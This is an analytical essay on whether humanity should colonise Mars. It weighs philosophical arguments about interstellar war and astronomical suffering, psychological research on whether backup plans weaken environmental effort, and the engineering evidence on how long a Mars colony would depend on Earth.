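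### Torres and a galaxy without police

In a 2018 paper in the journal *Futures*, the philosopher Émile Torres drew on Deudney's then unpublished book and extended its argument to the whole galaxy. In a summary for Nautilus the same year, Torres argued that as people spread to other worlds, natural selection and technological enhancement would split them into many species with different minds, languages and moral beliefs. These species would find it hard to trust one another. Each would arm itself for defence, and its neighbours would see the weapons as preparation for an attack and arm themselves in turn. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when everyone wants peace.

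On Earth, people escape this trap partly by living under a government that keeps order, which the philosopher Thomas Hobbes called the Leviathan. Torres argues that no Leviathan could police a galaxy, because help would come too late. For example, the star Gliese 581 is about 20 light-years away, so a call for help from there would take about 20 years to reach Earth. Ships travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would then take another 80 years to arrive.

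Torres also thinks deterrence would fail. Among billions of species, the victim of an attack might not know whom to retaliate against, and new weapons have often appeared before any defence against them. A species might then attack first simply because it feared what a neighbour would do later. Torres concludes that the chance of human annihilation "could actually rise rather than fall" in a colonised universe, and wants to delay colonisation for as long as possible.

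The philosopher John Danaher's blog essay *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018) reduces the argument to two premises: avoiding a catastrophic war in space requires some kind of Leviathan, and nobody could build one. These premises imply that settlers could not rule out a catastrophic war, a much weaker claim than that one is likely. Danaher objects that people who act on every remote possibility would also have to avoid many ordinary activities. He also thinks distance would make war less likely, because colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate would have little to fight about.

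Danaher is right that distance removes many motives for war, but it doesn't remove the fear that drives the security dilemma. A colony that knew almost nothing about its neighbour's weapons might worry about them more.

### Ćirković's replies

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković (2019) thinks Torres conflates three very different projects: settling the Solar System, settling nearby stars and settling other galaxies. Ćirković calls communication delays of minutes or hours within the Solar System trivial. Delays of years or decades between nearby stars would be comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people lived longer. In Ćirković's view, only delays of thousands of years or more would have the consequences Torres describes. Ćirković finds the suggestion that a colony on Mars would lead to new species and deadly conflict unsupported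 and naive.

This seems correct as a reply to Torres. A radio message takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a government or court could cover both planets if people agreed to set one up. New species would take a very long time to evolve there without genetic engineering. But Mars is also close enough for Earth's weapons and politics to reach it, so the reply doesn't refute Deudney's argument.

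Ćirković also argues that interstellar war would hardly be worth fighting. Defenders would have better information and shorter supply lines, and could destroy whatever the attackers had come for. Raiders seeking resources could go to billions of undefended stars instead. Torres suggests that future weapons might destroy whole galaxies, but Ćirković calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take about 6 × 10^50 joules, as much as converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy would release. Even with that much energy, the process would take tens of millions of years.

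These objections apply strongly to wars of conquest and galaxy-destroying weapons, but less to a pre-emptive strike on a single planet, where the attacker only wants to be rid of the victim. The advantages of defence that Ćirković lists also come from interstellar distances, whereas Earth and Mars are only a few months' travel apart.

Two of the other replies are weaker. Ćirković expects civilisations that have moved beyond biology to leave aggression behind, since aggression came from natural selection. That is possible, but Torres's security dilemma can arise from fear alone. Ćirković also contends that if diversity leads to war, then diversity on Earth is dangerous too, and Torres's reasoning would justify suppressing it. But Torres blames diversity combined with distances that rule out a common government, whereas people on Earth can share courts and police however much they differ.

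In the 2022 essay, Ćirković adds that it is hypocritical to worry about wars in the distant future when people can already destroy their only planetary habitat, and that this threat will remain until they have another. This repeats the insurance argument. People would still have their present weapons after founding a second home, and the dispute is about whether they would also make new enemies.

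### Kovic's list

The most systematic survey of the dangers is *Risks of space colonization* (2021), by the independent researcher Marko Kovic. Kovic calls colonisation "humankind's best bet for long-term survival" but thinks its risks could outweigh all its benefits. Kovic sorts the risks into misplaced priorities, moral "aberration" and conflict. The last column of the table below gives the least that would have to happen for each danger to arise, and is not from Kovic.

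| Type | Danger | What it would take |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Priorities | People neglect existing threats, or speed up technologies that create new ones | Serious preparations to leave |
| Aberration | Settlers wipe out alien life, probably microbes | A landing on a world that has some |
| Aberration | Very many people live worse lives than people do now | One large colony |
| Aberration | Suffering spreads on an astronomical scale, for instance among wild animals or simulated minds | Many settled worlds, or vast computers |
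| Aberration | People ignore alien suffering they could relieve | Contact with beings that suffer |
| Conflict | A colony fights for independence | One colony that can survive alone |
| Conflict | Extremists found "reactionary" colonies that reject Earth's moral standards | One colony |
| Conflict | Colonies fight one another | Several colonies |
| Conflict | Settlers meet a hostile intelligence | Another intelligent species |

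A war of independence is the most plausible conflict for Mars, because colonies have often fought their rulers. Yet Canada and Australia became independent of Britain without a war, and holding a planet six months away by force would be expensive. Haqq-Misra's proposal to make Mars independent before anyone lands would remove the main cause of such a war. Kovic's own answer is for countries to agree on governance rules early and keep them easy to revise, because nobody can foresee what settlers will need.

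Ćirković calls it arrogant to lecture people who will live centuries from now about reactionary colonies. That criticism would be fair if Kovic were concerned only with settlers' political preferences, but it is less fair if a colony keeps slaves.

### Who would build a colony, and when

In *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation* (2022), Gottlieb, who defended colonisation against Stoner, expects a colony big enough to protect humanity to take at least a century, so the people who paid for it would be dead before it worked.

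Most people give much less weight to benefits that distant. In a 1992 survey, Maureen Cropper and colleagues found that respondents would give up 45 lives in a hundred years' time to save one now, which amounts to discounting lives by almost 4% a year. The result depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. Ratios in another survey reached 243 to 1, but when Shane Frederick asked people how many lives saved in the future would be as good as one saved now, the typical ratio was only 3.2 to 1. Each generation also has a reason to leave the burden to the next, which will have the same reason to put it off.

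Gottlieb therefore doubts that democracies will build a colony well ahead of any emergency. They might build one in a panic, for example after learning that an asteroid would strike in three years, and make mistakes that nobody could correct. Or a totalitarian regime might build one, because a ruling party determined to stay in power for ever would care about the distant future and could force people to work towards it. So a colony may be most likely under the conditions where the threat of immense suffering is greatest.

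The totalitarian case is more convincing. A colony hastily built in three years would most likely kill its settlers, which would be a tragedy but not suffering on an astronomical scale. A lasting tyranny could cause far more suffering, particularly where the authorities control the air supply.

Gottlieb's argument is about states, but the organisation trying hardest to reach Mars is a company, SpaceX, which is not under threat from an asteroid and does not need to win elections. Its settlers might not be free. Waller (2024), writing in a US military journal, expects companies and governments to found settlements together, and asks which kind of authoritarian rule is most likely to develop in them.

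Gottlieb still favours colonisation. To make it happen under better conditions, he recommends citizens' assemblies or a second legislative chamber that would represent only future generations. Either might also help with climate change, where the benefits of acting come sooner than a colony's but still largely after the next election.

### Why survival may not be the only measure

Humanity could survive and still endure a great deal of misery. If the population grew a thousandfold and 1% of people had wretched lives, they would outnumber everyone alive today by ten to one. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* argues that preventing extinction makes a future with space settlement more likely but does not reliably make that future good.

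Ćirković replies that such arguments rest on negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters far more than creating happiness, which few philosophers hold. That is a good reply to anyone who would give up any amount of happiness to prevent some suffering. But Kovic holds a weaker version, in which happiness counts, though less than suffering. Even someone who weighs the two equally has to ask whether settling space would create more suffering than happiness.

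*The Case Against The Stars* (2026), by the philosopher Caleb Peppiatt, proposes that nobody start irreversible colonisation until people have shown that they can limit the suffering it might cause. The proposal covers colonies that could survive without Earth and spread to other worlds, but would allow a Mars base that relied on Earth.

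## Whether the promise of Mars weakens the will to protect Earth

Some critics think the idea of a Mars colony could do harm even if nobody ever built one, because people who believed humanity had a second planet would do less to protect Earth. This is a concern about moral hazard, the insurers' term for taking less care when one expects to be protected.

Mars does not fit the definition well, because a colony would not protect the people left on Earth. If a million places were assigned at random, each person would have about a one in 8,000 chance of getting one, and so only about 0.01% less reason to care what happened to Earth. A purely self-interested person would hardly change their behaviour. The claim is more plausible if it is about feelings, since people might relax because the future seems to be in good hands, or because they care about the species and think it is safe.

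Ord's rough estimates put climate change's contribution to existential risk this century at between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points, counting direct and indirect effects. The illustrative colony attempt, with a 30% chance of success, would reduce existential risk by only 0.03 percentage points. Talk of Mars would cancel that benefit if it made the climate risk just 3% to 15% larger.

### Who makes the claim

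Chico News & Review's *Project Censored dispatch* (2025) contrasts climate protesters' longtime slogan, "There is no Planet B", with the marketing of Mars as a Planet B. In *Building a Planet B for Humanity Isn't a Good Enough Reason*, a Space.com article, the anthropologist Kathryn Denning calls the argument for a backup planet a dangerous narrative and doubts that one is feasible.

In 2022 Zara Zimbardo and Patrick Reinsborough coined the word "Marsification" with the Bureau of Linguistical Reality, an art project that invents words for life on a changing planet. The word refers to fantasies of technological rescue that divert attention from the damage the economy does to Earth. To "marsify" can also mean to tackle a problem in the least likely and most grandiose way.

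Specialists have also raised the worry that calling Mars a spare planet could weaken people's resolve to look after Earth. It was one theme in a policy Delphi that Profitiliotis and Haqq-Misra (2023) report in *The Future of Space Activities and Preservation on Mars*. In this method, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see summaries of one another's answers, which is meant to bring out opposing views. The theme came from the first round, which seventeen experts in fields from astrobiology to space law completed in 2021. The researchers never put the idea to a vote, and they warn that such themes are opinions and not a consensus. In the second round, they asked 14 of the experts whether humanity should establish a long-term presence on Mars and become multiplanetary. Six agreed and four disagreed.

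### Does seeing Earth from space make people greener?

Others believe that space makes people care more about Earth. Some astronomers interviewed for *What trade-off for astronomy between greenhouse gas emissions and the societal benefits?* (2024) see it as part of their job to tell the public that there is no Planet B. They know of many planets around other stars, but they know that nobody can reach them.

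Studying lifeless planets can teach people about Earth. *The Ecological Significance of the Overview Effect* (Voski, 2019) notes that James Lovelock formulated the Gaia hypothesis, which treats life on Earth as a single interacting system, after NASA asked him to advise on experiments to look for life on Mars. Those experiments flew on the uncrewed Viking landers.

Many astronauts report a change in outlook after seeing the whole Earth from space, which the writer Frank White named the overview effect in 1987. Voski interviewed 13 career astronauts and one space tourist, and concluded that the experience had made their attitudes and behaviour greener. But the study had no comparison group, and astronauts who felt strongly about the environment may have been more willing to be interviewed.

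van Horen, Meijers and colleagues (2024), in *Observing the earth from space*, tested the effect with virtual reality. In their first experiment, 145 students spent seven minutes watching Earth from space, travelling through stars with no Earth in view, or doing puzzles. The researchers then asked how much of a €25 prize they would give to a conservation charity if they won it. The average was €13.75 for those who had seen Earth, €15.01 for those who had seen only stars, and €14.36 for those who had done puzzles.

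The second experiment had 304 students and used a 15-minute video. Students who saw the video with music and a meditative voice-over pledged an average of €16.13, against about €13.20 in each of two comparison groups, but that difference could be due to chance. Those who saw it without the voice-over pledged about €12. Two, four and six days later, the researchers asked the students what they had eaten and found no effect on how much meat or dairy they consumed.

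More encouragingly, the University of Iowa (2025) reports that its own researchers found that videos combining facts, pictures of Earth from space and a message from an astronaut gave viewers a more favourable opinion of renewable energy. However, changing someone's opinion just after a video is easier than changing what they eat for a week.

Even if the overview effect is strong, it is a poor argument for a Mars colony. Astronauts experience it in Earth orbit or near the Moon, where Earth looks large or at least recognisable, but from Mars, Earth would look like a bright star.

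### What people say about Mars and Earth

No published experiment or survey appears to measure how messages about colonising Mars affect people's environmental attitudes or behaviour. A few surveys record people's views on space and the environment, but they do not show whether one view causes the other.

In a survey by the Pew Research Center (2023), 50% of Americans said that monitoring Earth's climate should be a top priority for NASA, compared with 11% for sending astronauts to Mars. The figure for Mars was 18% in 2018, so public enthusiasm fell during the years when SpaceX began test-flying Starship.

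British children seem to hope both to settle Mars and to protect Earth. Francis (2019), in *Almost half of UK children believe Mars colony will be established*, describes a poll in which nearly half expected a Mars colony in their lifetime. Most also saw space exploration as an inevitable response to climate change, which is close to the belief that critics fear. Yet Earth's environmental problems were high on the list of things they wanted to fix.

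In *Protecting the Planet or Destroying the Universe?*, Hornsey, Fielding and colleagues (2022) surveyed 4,819 people in 27 countries and another 607 in the United States. They found broad support for mining asteroids. Support was unrelated to whether people saw Earth's ecology as fragile or thought nature could look after itself, so the study gives no sign that enthusiasm for space goes with indifference to Earth. Views on a colony could differ, however, because asteroid mining does not offer anyone a new home.

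### Experiments on geoengineering

The experiments closest to this question are about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight, for example with particles released in the stratosphere. Like settling Mars, it is a technical backup that might make cutting emissions seem less urgent.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, tested this on 2,284 Americans and hid the study's purpose so that people would not give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Everyone read short texts on abortion and gene editing, plus a third on solar geoengineering, ordinary ways of cutting emissions, or racism, depending on their group. Participants earned a few pence by answering questions about the texts, and could donate the money to climate charities. The researchers also counted clicks on climate petitions, and asked about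 support for a carbon tax and plans to cut emissions. Reading about geoengineering made no significant difference, and further tests counted against a meaningfully large effect.

The experiment may still have missed an effect big enough to matter. The researchers chose a sample size that would give them a 95% chance of detecting an effect that explained about 1% of the variation in people's responses. Psychologists would call that effect very small, but if donations varied as much as they did in van Horen's first experiment, it would change the average gift by more than a tenth.

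In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner studied behaviour on Facebook with advertisements for a large American environmental group that about 340,000 people saw. In one of their three experiments, some users saw an advertisement asking whether clean technology could help with climate change, and others saw one asking about solar geoengineering. In the broadest sample, 1.76% of those who saw the clean technology advertisement "liked" the group's page, compared with 1.61% of those who saw the geoengineering one. The difference was not significant.

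Only extreme messages had a noticeable effect. Among users interested in "chemtrails", a conspiracy theory about aircraft spraying chemicals, 0.73% responded to an advertisement that presented geoengineering as part of sensible policy, compared with 2.83% for one that attacked it as an oil-industry excuse. Merk and Wagner acknowledge that a "like" is a small action. It shows much less commitment than paying a higher fuel bill.

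In one laboratory game, having a backup led people to invest more in reducing a shared loss. *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 120 students in groups of three, which were reshuffled after each of 15 rounds. In every round, each student had 100 tokens and could invest some to reduce a coming loss for the whole group. Students invested about 48 tokens on average during the first five rounds. Some then gained the option of using geoengineering after they had invested. Over the remaining rounds, those with the option invested 41 tokens on average, while those without it invested 33.

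This probably happened because the students feared one another. Whoever wanted the most geoengineering set the level for the whole group, and too much of it was costly. Groups ended up with about 25% more than was best for them. By investing more at the start, a student could reduce the need for geoengineering and so limit the harm others might do with it.

Earlier studies had mixed results. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo cite one in which reading about geoengineering reduced support for cutting emissions, two in which it increased support for climate action, and one in which it had no effect.

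### How far the results carry over to Mars

Geoengineering is a much better substitute for cutting emissions than Mars is. It might cool the whole planet within a few years, whereas a colony would take decades to build and would leave nearly everyone on a damaged Earth. If hearing about geoengineering does not make people less willing to cut emissions, hearing about Mars probably won't make them much less willing.

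However, geoengineering frightens many people, and that fear may push them to cut emissions, which would hide some of the moral hazard. Mars is more likely to excite them, so there may be no fear to offset complacency. The extra investment in Cherry's game is especially unlikely to carry over to Mars, because a neighbour who moves there does not force anyone else to go. The experiments also lasted at most about an hour, while people hear about Mars for years from films, companies and famous entrepreneurs.

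Research on faith in science may be closer to the promise of Mars, because it concerns a general hope that technology will solve our problems. *Start making sense* (Rutjens, 2012) describes four experiments that Rutjens ran with Marijn Meijers, three of which used invented newspaper articles. Some students read that science was advancing rapidly, bringing better treatments for cancer, and electric cars and floating cities to deal with climate change. Others read that progress was too slow to solve urgent problems.

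In one experiment with 41 students, readers of the optimistic article scored 5.15 out of 7 for environmental attitudes and intentions, against 5.95 for readers of the pessimistic one. Readers of the optimistic article also chose fewer organic products on an imaginary shopping trip, 1.95 out of 6 against 3.10, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. In another experiment, 84 students imagined running a polluting factory and decided how often to pay for its filters. Readers of the optimistic article ran the filters 70% of the time, against 83% for readers of the pessimistic one.

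Meijers and Rutjens think that people want the world to feel orderly, and take action themselves when science does not seem to have things under control. In support of this, the difference over the filters disappeared among students who first recalled an event they had fully controlled.

The samples were small, and no group read a neutral article, so the optimistic article may have discouraged students or the pessimistic one may have motivated them. The data fit the title of the thesis manuscript, "Questioning science fosters sustainable behavior", as well as that of the published version, *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour* (2014). Optimism can also have the opposite effect. In an experiment with 140 North American adults, invented good news about the environment made people more hopeful, and the hope contributed to greener behaviour.

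If Mars does make people complacent, it probably does so in much the same way as the optimistic article. Stories about cheap batteries or fusion power should then have the same effect, and Mars would be a small part of a much wider problem. Researchers could test this cheaply by repeating Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's experiment with one text about a future city on Mars, one about Mars as a lifeless desert, and one on an unrelated subject.

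### Politicians and wealthy funders

None of these experiments tested politicians or billionaires, whose decisions matter far more than students' purchases. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe the closest test, a climate disaster game from 2022. Players acting as citizens showed no moral hazard, but players acting as policymakers somewhat expected citizens to show it. Real politicians might make the same mistake and avoid a useful backup because they underestimate the public.

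Politicians could also use Mars as an excuse for neglecting Earth, even if they didn't believe the excuse. That would be harmful, but it would not be moral hazard, because Mars would not have changed what they wanted to do. The White House's attempt to cut NASA's Earth science while adding money for Mars is weak evidence of moral hazard, since Vought had proposed deep cuts to space science years before.

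The claim is more plausible for wealthy funders. The Humanist's *The Ethics of Escape* asks whether space colonisation is an "elitist escape hatch". A billionaire might be able to buy a place in a colony, so the odds of one in 8,000 would not apply. But colonists would spend most of their lives under a layer of soil and depend on spare parts from Earth. Anyone rich enough to go could live far more comfortably in one of the safer parts of Earth.

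The actions of Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos, the best-known space billionaires, do not settle the matter, because nobody knows what either man would have done for Earth if he had never cared about space. Musk expanded Tesla's electric car business while planning a city on Mars. Bezos pledged $10 billion for climate and nature in 2020, a year before he flew to space, so the overview effect cannot explain the pledge.

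## How long a Mars colony would depend on Earth

Every view so far depends on when a Mars colony could survive without Earth. Until then, the colony offers no insurance, because a collapse on Earth would kill the settlers too. A later date strengthens critics' case for spending on Earth first and makes it more misleading to call Mars a spare planet. Deudney's fear that settlers could ruin Earth and survive also applies only once they no longer need shipments from Earth.

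### What one person uses in a day

A colony must supply its people with air, water and food. Over 900 days, one crew member consumes 2,250 kg of water and 1,359 kg of food, and produces 1,612 kg of metabolic waste and 4,156 kg of exhaled moisture and used wash water, according to *Human Exploration Beyond Low Earth Orbit*, a NASA life-support paper (Monje, Fischer and colleagues, 2025). The inputs also include oxygen and wash water, and the outputs include carbon dioxide. The figures for the two gases are standard values, and the amount of incoming wash water is calculated to make inputs equal outputs.

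| Goes in | kg a day | Comes out | kg a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxygen | 0.8 | Carbon dioxide | 1.0 |
| Drinking and cooking water | 2.5 | Urine, faeces and other metabolic waste | 1.8 |
| Food, including the water in it | 1.5 | Exhaled moisture and used wash water | 4.6 |
| Wash water | 2.6 | | |
| Total | 7.4 | Total | 7.4 |

That comes to 2.7 tonnes per person per year. Engineers call the share of a material, by mass, that a system recycles its closure. If closure is *c*, then

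new supply needed each year = 2.7 tonnes × number of people × (1 − *c*).

The last column below assumes that each ship carries 100 tonnes and that ships leave every 26 months.

| Closure | Crew of ten, per year | City of a million, per year | Ships per launch window for the city |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 2.7 tonnes | 270,000 tonnes | 5,800 |
| 98% | 540 kg | 54,000 tonnes | 1,150 |
| 99.9% | 27 kg | 2,700 tonnes | 58 |

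At 98% closure, a quarter of one ship's cargo would keep ten people supplied for 50 years. A city with the same closure would need more than a thousand ships in every launch window, so it would have to replace its losses with materials from Mars. This is possible in principle, because Mars has water ice, carbon dioxide, some nitrogen, and phosphorus in its rocks. Digging up and processing 54,000 tonnes a year, or about 150 tonnes a day, would be a modest mining operation by Earth's standards. A colony can survive with imperfect recycling as long as it can keep its recycling and mining machines working without parts from Earth.

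### The space station

The best-tested life-support system is on the International Space Station. It distils the crew's urine, adds moisture from the cabin air and purifies the mixture into drinking water. It has recovered 98% of this water, but Monje and colleagues note that a significant amount is lost in faeces and damp towels. The station still needs deliveries of food, water, nitrogen, filter materials and a toxic chromium compound for treating urine.

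Oxygen is harder to recover. Equipment on the station splits water into oxygen, which the crew breathes, and hydrogen. A Sabatier reactor then combines the hydrogen with carbon dioxide from the crew's breath:

CO₂ + 4H₂ → CH₄ + 2H₂O

The station recycles the water and vents the methane into space. Splitting water yields two molecules of hydrogen for each molecule of oxygen, and people exhale nearly one molecule of carbon dioxide for each molecule of oxygen they use. The reaction needs four molecules of hydrogen for each molecule of carbon dioxide, so the hydrogen runs out with about half of the carbon dioxide left over. The station can therefore recover only about half of its oxygen, and less when the reactor breaks down.

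Astronauts have grown lettuce and a few other crops on the station, but nearly all of their food comes from Earth. At these rates, the person in the first table would need about 0.1 kg of new water, 0.4 kg of oxygen and 1.5 kg of food a day, or 2.0 kg of the 7.4 kg total. Closure for all supplies together is then about 73%, not 98%. If everyone took a shower and all the water was recycled, closure would rise even though deliveries stayed the same.

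### Living on plants in sealed buildings

Growing plants could close most of the remaining gap. Soviet scientists in Krasnoyarsk, Siberia, tested this in BIOS-3, a sealed underground steel structure of 315 cubic metres completed in 1972. Wheat, vegetables and algae grew there under xenon lamps. In the longest test, three people stayed inside for 180 days. They recycled nearly all their air and most of their water, and grew about half their food. But they also ate dried meat from outside, and dried and stored their faeces instead of using them as fertiliser. The building drew about 400 kilowatts from a hydroelectric power station, or more than 130 kilowatts per person.

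Biosphere 2, a privately funded glass and steel complex in Arizona, was far larger. It contained a farm, a small rainforest, a savanna, a desert, a marsh and an artificial ocean with a coral reef, and eight people lived there from 1991 to 1993. The sealed air expanded by day and shrank at night, so the designers connected the building to two "lungs", chambers with flexible membranes that rose and fell to keep the pressure steady.

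Over the first 16 months in Biosphere 2, oxygen fell from 20.9% of the air to about 14.5%, which left the crew as short of breath as people high in the Andes. The building held about 180,000 cubic metres of air, so about 13 tonnes of oxygen had disappeared. The eight crew members would have used only 3.3 tonnes in that time, and the plants should have replaced most of it.

The main cause was the soil. The designers had filled the farm with rich soil, full of compost, and its microbes used up oxygen as they broke down the organic matter. That should have produced a matching amount of carbon dioxide, but much less turned up in the air than the missing oxygen implied. Jeffrey Severinghaus, Wallace Broecker and colleagues solved the puzzle in 1994 by analysing the building's concrete. Carbon dioxide had reacted with calcium hydroxide in the bare concrete walls to form calcium carbonate, the main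 ingredient of limestone:

CO₂ + Ca(OH)₂ → CaCO₃ + H₂O

This locked up the carbon and its attached oxygen, so plants could no longer release the oxygen by photosynthesis. In January 1993 the managers began pumping in oxygen from outside. On Mars, settlers could make oxygen from ice or carbon dioxide, but they would have to spot the problem in time. The farm also supplied only about four-fifths of the crew's food, which left them hungry. A second crew moved in during 1994 and left after about six months because of a dispute over the project's management.

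China's Lunar Palace 1, at Beihang University in Beijing, came closer to a working system. *Advancements in Mars Habitation Technologies and Terrestrial Simulation Projects* (2025) describes a 500-cubic-metre building with two plant cabins, living quarters and a room for raising insects, which provided protein. From May 2017 to May 2018, two groups of four took turns inside for periods of 60, 200 and 110 days, 370 days in all. The crews spent more than four hours a day tending the plants. According to its designers, the system was about 98% closed, with the crews recycling all of their oxygen and water and growing most of their food.

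This is a better result than the station's 98%, because it includes food. But the crew burned part of its plant waste and composted the rest with its faeces. Monje and colleagues regard waste as the main gap in nearly all of these tests. The minerals in stored or burned waste do not return to the plants, so the crops gradually need more fertiliser from outside. MELiSSA, the European programme, recycles waste more thoroughly but has so far used rats in place of a human crew.

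### NASA's four stages

To close this gap, Monje and colleagues propose developing life support in four stages, first on the Moon and later on Mars:

- **Survival:** the habitat recycles air and water as the space station does, and stores its waste.
- **Intermediate:** bioreactors turn faeces, food scraps and wash water into clean water and fertiliser. The crew uses local ice but still imports food, oxygen and nitrogen.
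- **Sustainable:** plants supply most of the food for a crew of four, with some packaged meals.
- **Mature:** other bioreactors make fuel, proteins, medicines and building materials, and the population can grow.

The station's air and water equipment scores 9 on NASA's nine-point readiness scale because it already works in space, while the reactors for faeces and food scraps score 5. Monje and colleagues expect it to take six years to finish the waste equipment and combine it with the rest, in time for a permanent lunar habitat in 2035. Even at its mature stage, the system would not make pumps or computer chips.

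### Spare parts

All the sealed buildings relied on the outside world for electricity, tools and replacement parts. They also had Earth's gravity and little radiation, and anyone who fell seriously ill could leave. The experiments tested whether people could live on recycled supplies, but not whether they could maintain the recycling system without outside help.

The International Space Station shows how hard maintenance is. NASA engineers estimated that it receives about 3 tonnes of spare parts a year, with about 13 tonnes stored on board and another 18 tonnes ready on the ground. For a crew of six, the yearly deliveries come to 500 kg per person. That covers the whole station, not just life support, but it is nine times the mass of air, water and food that each person would need from Earth if 98% were recycled. The engineers expected the crew never to use about 95% of the stock, but they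 could not tell in advance which parts would be needed.

In 2014 Sydney Do and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed Mars One, a Dutch plan to send settlers four at a time with no way back. In their simulation, the crops made so much oxygen that the habitat had to vent air to limit the risk of fire. It then ran out of nitrogen to replace that air, and the first settler died after about 68 days. Equipment that removes only the oxygen would prevent this. Spare parts were a more lasting problem. After about 11 years, they made up 62% of the mass the programme had shipped to Mars.

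### Making everything

To stop importing spare parts, a colony would have to make them itself, which would require mines, refineries, chemical plants and machine shops. A 1980 NASA study of a lunar factory that could build copies of itself estimated that the factory could make 90% to 96% of its parts by mass and would have to import the rest. Engineers call such imports, which include computer chips and precision bearings, "vitamin parts" because they weigh little but the factory could not run without them.

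Computer chips would be especially hard for a colony to make. The most advanced chipmaking machines contain about 100,000 components from thousands of suppliers. A colony would not need the best chips, since a 1970s processor can control a pump. But making even that processor requires extremely pure silicon and chemicals, as well as furnaces and optical equipment.

A colony with large stockpiles could survive for a long time before it was fully self-sustaining, and might use that time to build the missing industries. If each settler needed a kilogram of electronic parts a year, a century's supply for 10,000 people would weigh 1,000 tonnes, or ten shiploads. Well-packed chips can last for decades, but many medicines, rubber seals and lubricants can't, so the colony would need to make those much sooner.

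Robots could also reduce the number of workers a colony needs. In 2013 Philip Metzger and colleagues calculated that an industry on the Moon could become self-sufficient in about 20 years, starting with as little as 12 tonnes of landed equipment. In their plan, early machines make cruder copies of themselves, and later generations become more capable. People on Earth would steer the first machines by radio, which would be much harder on Mars because of the signal delay. The estimate also depends on steady advances in robotics, and nobody has tested such a system, even on Earth.

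### From 22 people to a million

Published estimates of the smallest viable colony range from 22 people to a million, mainly because they answer different questions.

The estimate of 22 people comes from a 2023 computer simulation by Edgar Arguello, Anamaria Berea and colleagues at George Mason University. They wanted to know how many people a colony needs to cope with stress and losses, so they gave each simulated settler one of four personality types and ran the colony for up to 28 years with accidents and late deliveries. This is a reasonable concern, because in Mars-500, a Russian experiment that shut six men in a mock spacecraft for 520 days, the crew became less cohesive after eight months. But the simulated settlers received supplies from Earth throughout, so 22 is an estimate for a base, not a self-sustaining colony.

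Jean-Marc Salotti, an engineer at the University of Bordeaux, estimated in 2020 that 110 people could survive on their own. Salotti compared the hours that settlers could work with the hours that survival would take, including farming, energy, industry and construction. Larger groups do better because they can share some of the work. A simplified version shows the logic. If each person can work *h* hours a day, needs *v* hours of work for their own upkeep, and shares *F* hours of common work with everyone else, the minimum population is

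*n* = *F* ÷ (*h* − *v*).

With 8 hours of work a day, 3 hours of individual upkeep and 550 hours of common work, *n* is 110. If upkeep takes 7 hours, *n* rises to 550. If the common work also grows tenfold because the colony has to make its own electronics, *n* is 5,500. These inputs are not Salotti's, but they show how much such an estimate depends on quantities nobody has measured on Mars.

Other researchers have estimated how many people an isolated group needs to stay genetically healthy. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi calculated in 2018 that 98 people on a starship journey lasting thousands of years could avoid harmful inbreeding if they followed strict rules about who had children with whom. The anthropologist Cameron Smith suggested 14,000 to 44,000 in 2014, partly to allow for a disaster on the way. Frozen sperm and embryos could lower these numbers considerably. Mouse sperm that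 spent almost six years freeze-dried on the International Space Station later produced healthy pups on Earth.

Musk's figure of a million people, which is also the condition for his share award, is a judgement rather than the result of a published model. It is his estimate of how many people a city would need to keep going if the ships stopped coming for any reason, which is the right question for the insurance argument. No country of a million people on Earth makes everything it uses, though this is partly because importing is cheaper. A colony that accepted simple technology and relied heavily on robots might manage with far fewer people, perhaps tens of thousands, but nobody has listed the jobs and machines it would need in enough detail to know.

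### Radiation, pregnancy and growing up

A fetus needs more protection from radiation than an adult does. On the open surface of Mars, it would receive 0.64 millisieverts a day, or about 170 over nine months. The American limit for a pregnant radiation worker is 5 millisieverts. Each square metre of Earth's surface is shielded by about 10 tonnes of air, and matching that mass on Mars would take nearly seven metres of soil. Settlers could build shelters that deep or dig them into hillsides, but doing so would make every home, clinic and school more expensive.

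The effects of low gravity are much less certain, because no mammal has gone from conception to birth in space. In 1979 Soviet scientists sent two male and five female rats into orbit together. Two of the females may have conceived, but none gave birth. In 1983 pregnant rats spent five days in orbit and later had live young on Earth. In 2021 Japanese researchers grew mouse embryos on the space station for four days, and some developed normally to the stage just before they would attach to the womb.

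All of those animals were weightless. Martian gravity, 38% of Earth's, might be enough for healthy bones, muscles and balance. The longest anyone has spent in partial gravity is about three days, on the Moon. Scientists could test the effects of Martian gravity by raising mice in a centrifuge in orbit, which would be cheap compared with a colony.

If the results were bad, settlers could spin the building. Rotation would have to supply a sideways pull of about 0.93 g, because

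√(0.38² + 0.93²) ≈ 1.

Reproducing Earth's gravity on Mars at four turns a minute would take a circular track with a radius of about 52 metres and a floor tilted at nearly 70 degrees. A clinic on such a track is conceivable. But if children had to live there until their bones stopped growing, the colony would need to house much of its population in rotating buildings and keep them turning without spare parts from Earth.

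### Starship in December 2026

SpaceX made progress this autumn on Starship, the rocket that would carry the settlers. It reached orbit for the first time on 28 September, on its 14th test flight. According to *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* (Foust, 2026), one of the upper stage's six engines shut down during ascent, but controllers continued the flight and the ship released 26 working satellites. They brought it down after less than two orbits instead of the planned six. On the next flight, in November, the ship completed 14 orbits and the launch tower caught it on its return, but SpaceX lost the booster. SpaceX has reflown boosters before but has not yet shown that it can quickly prepare either stage for another flight, according to *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (Wall, 2026). Musk's target is 10,000 launches a year by 2030.

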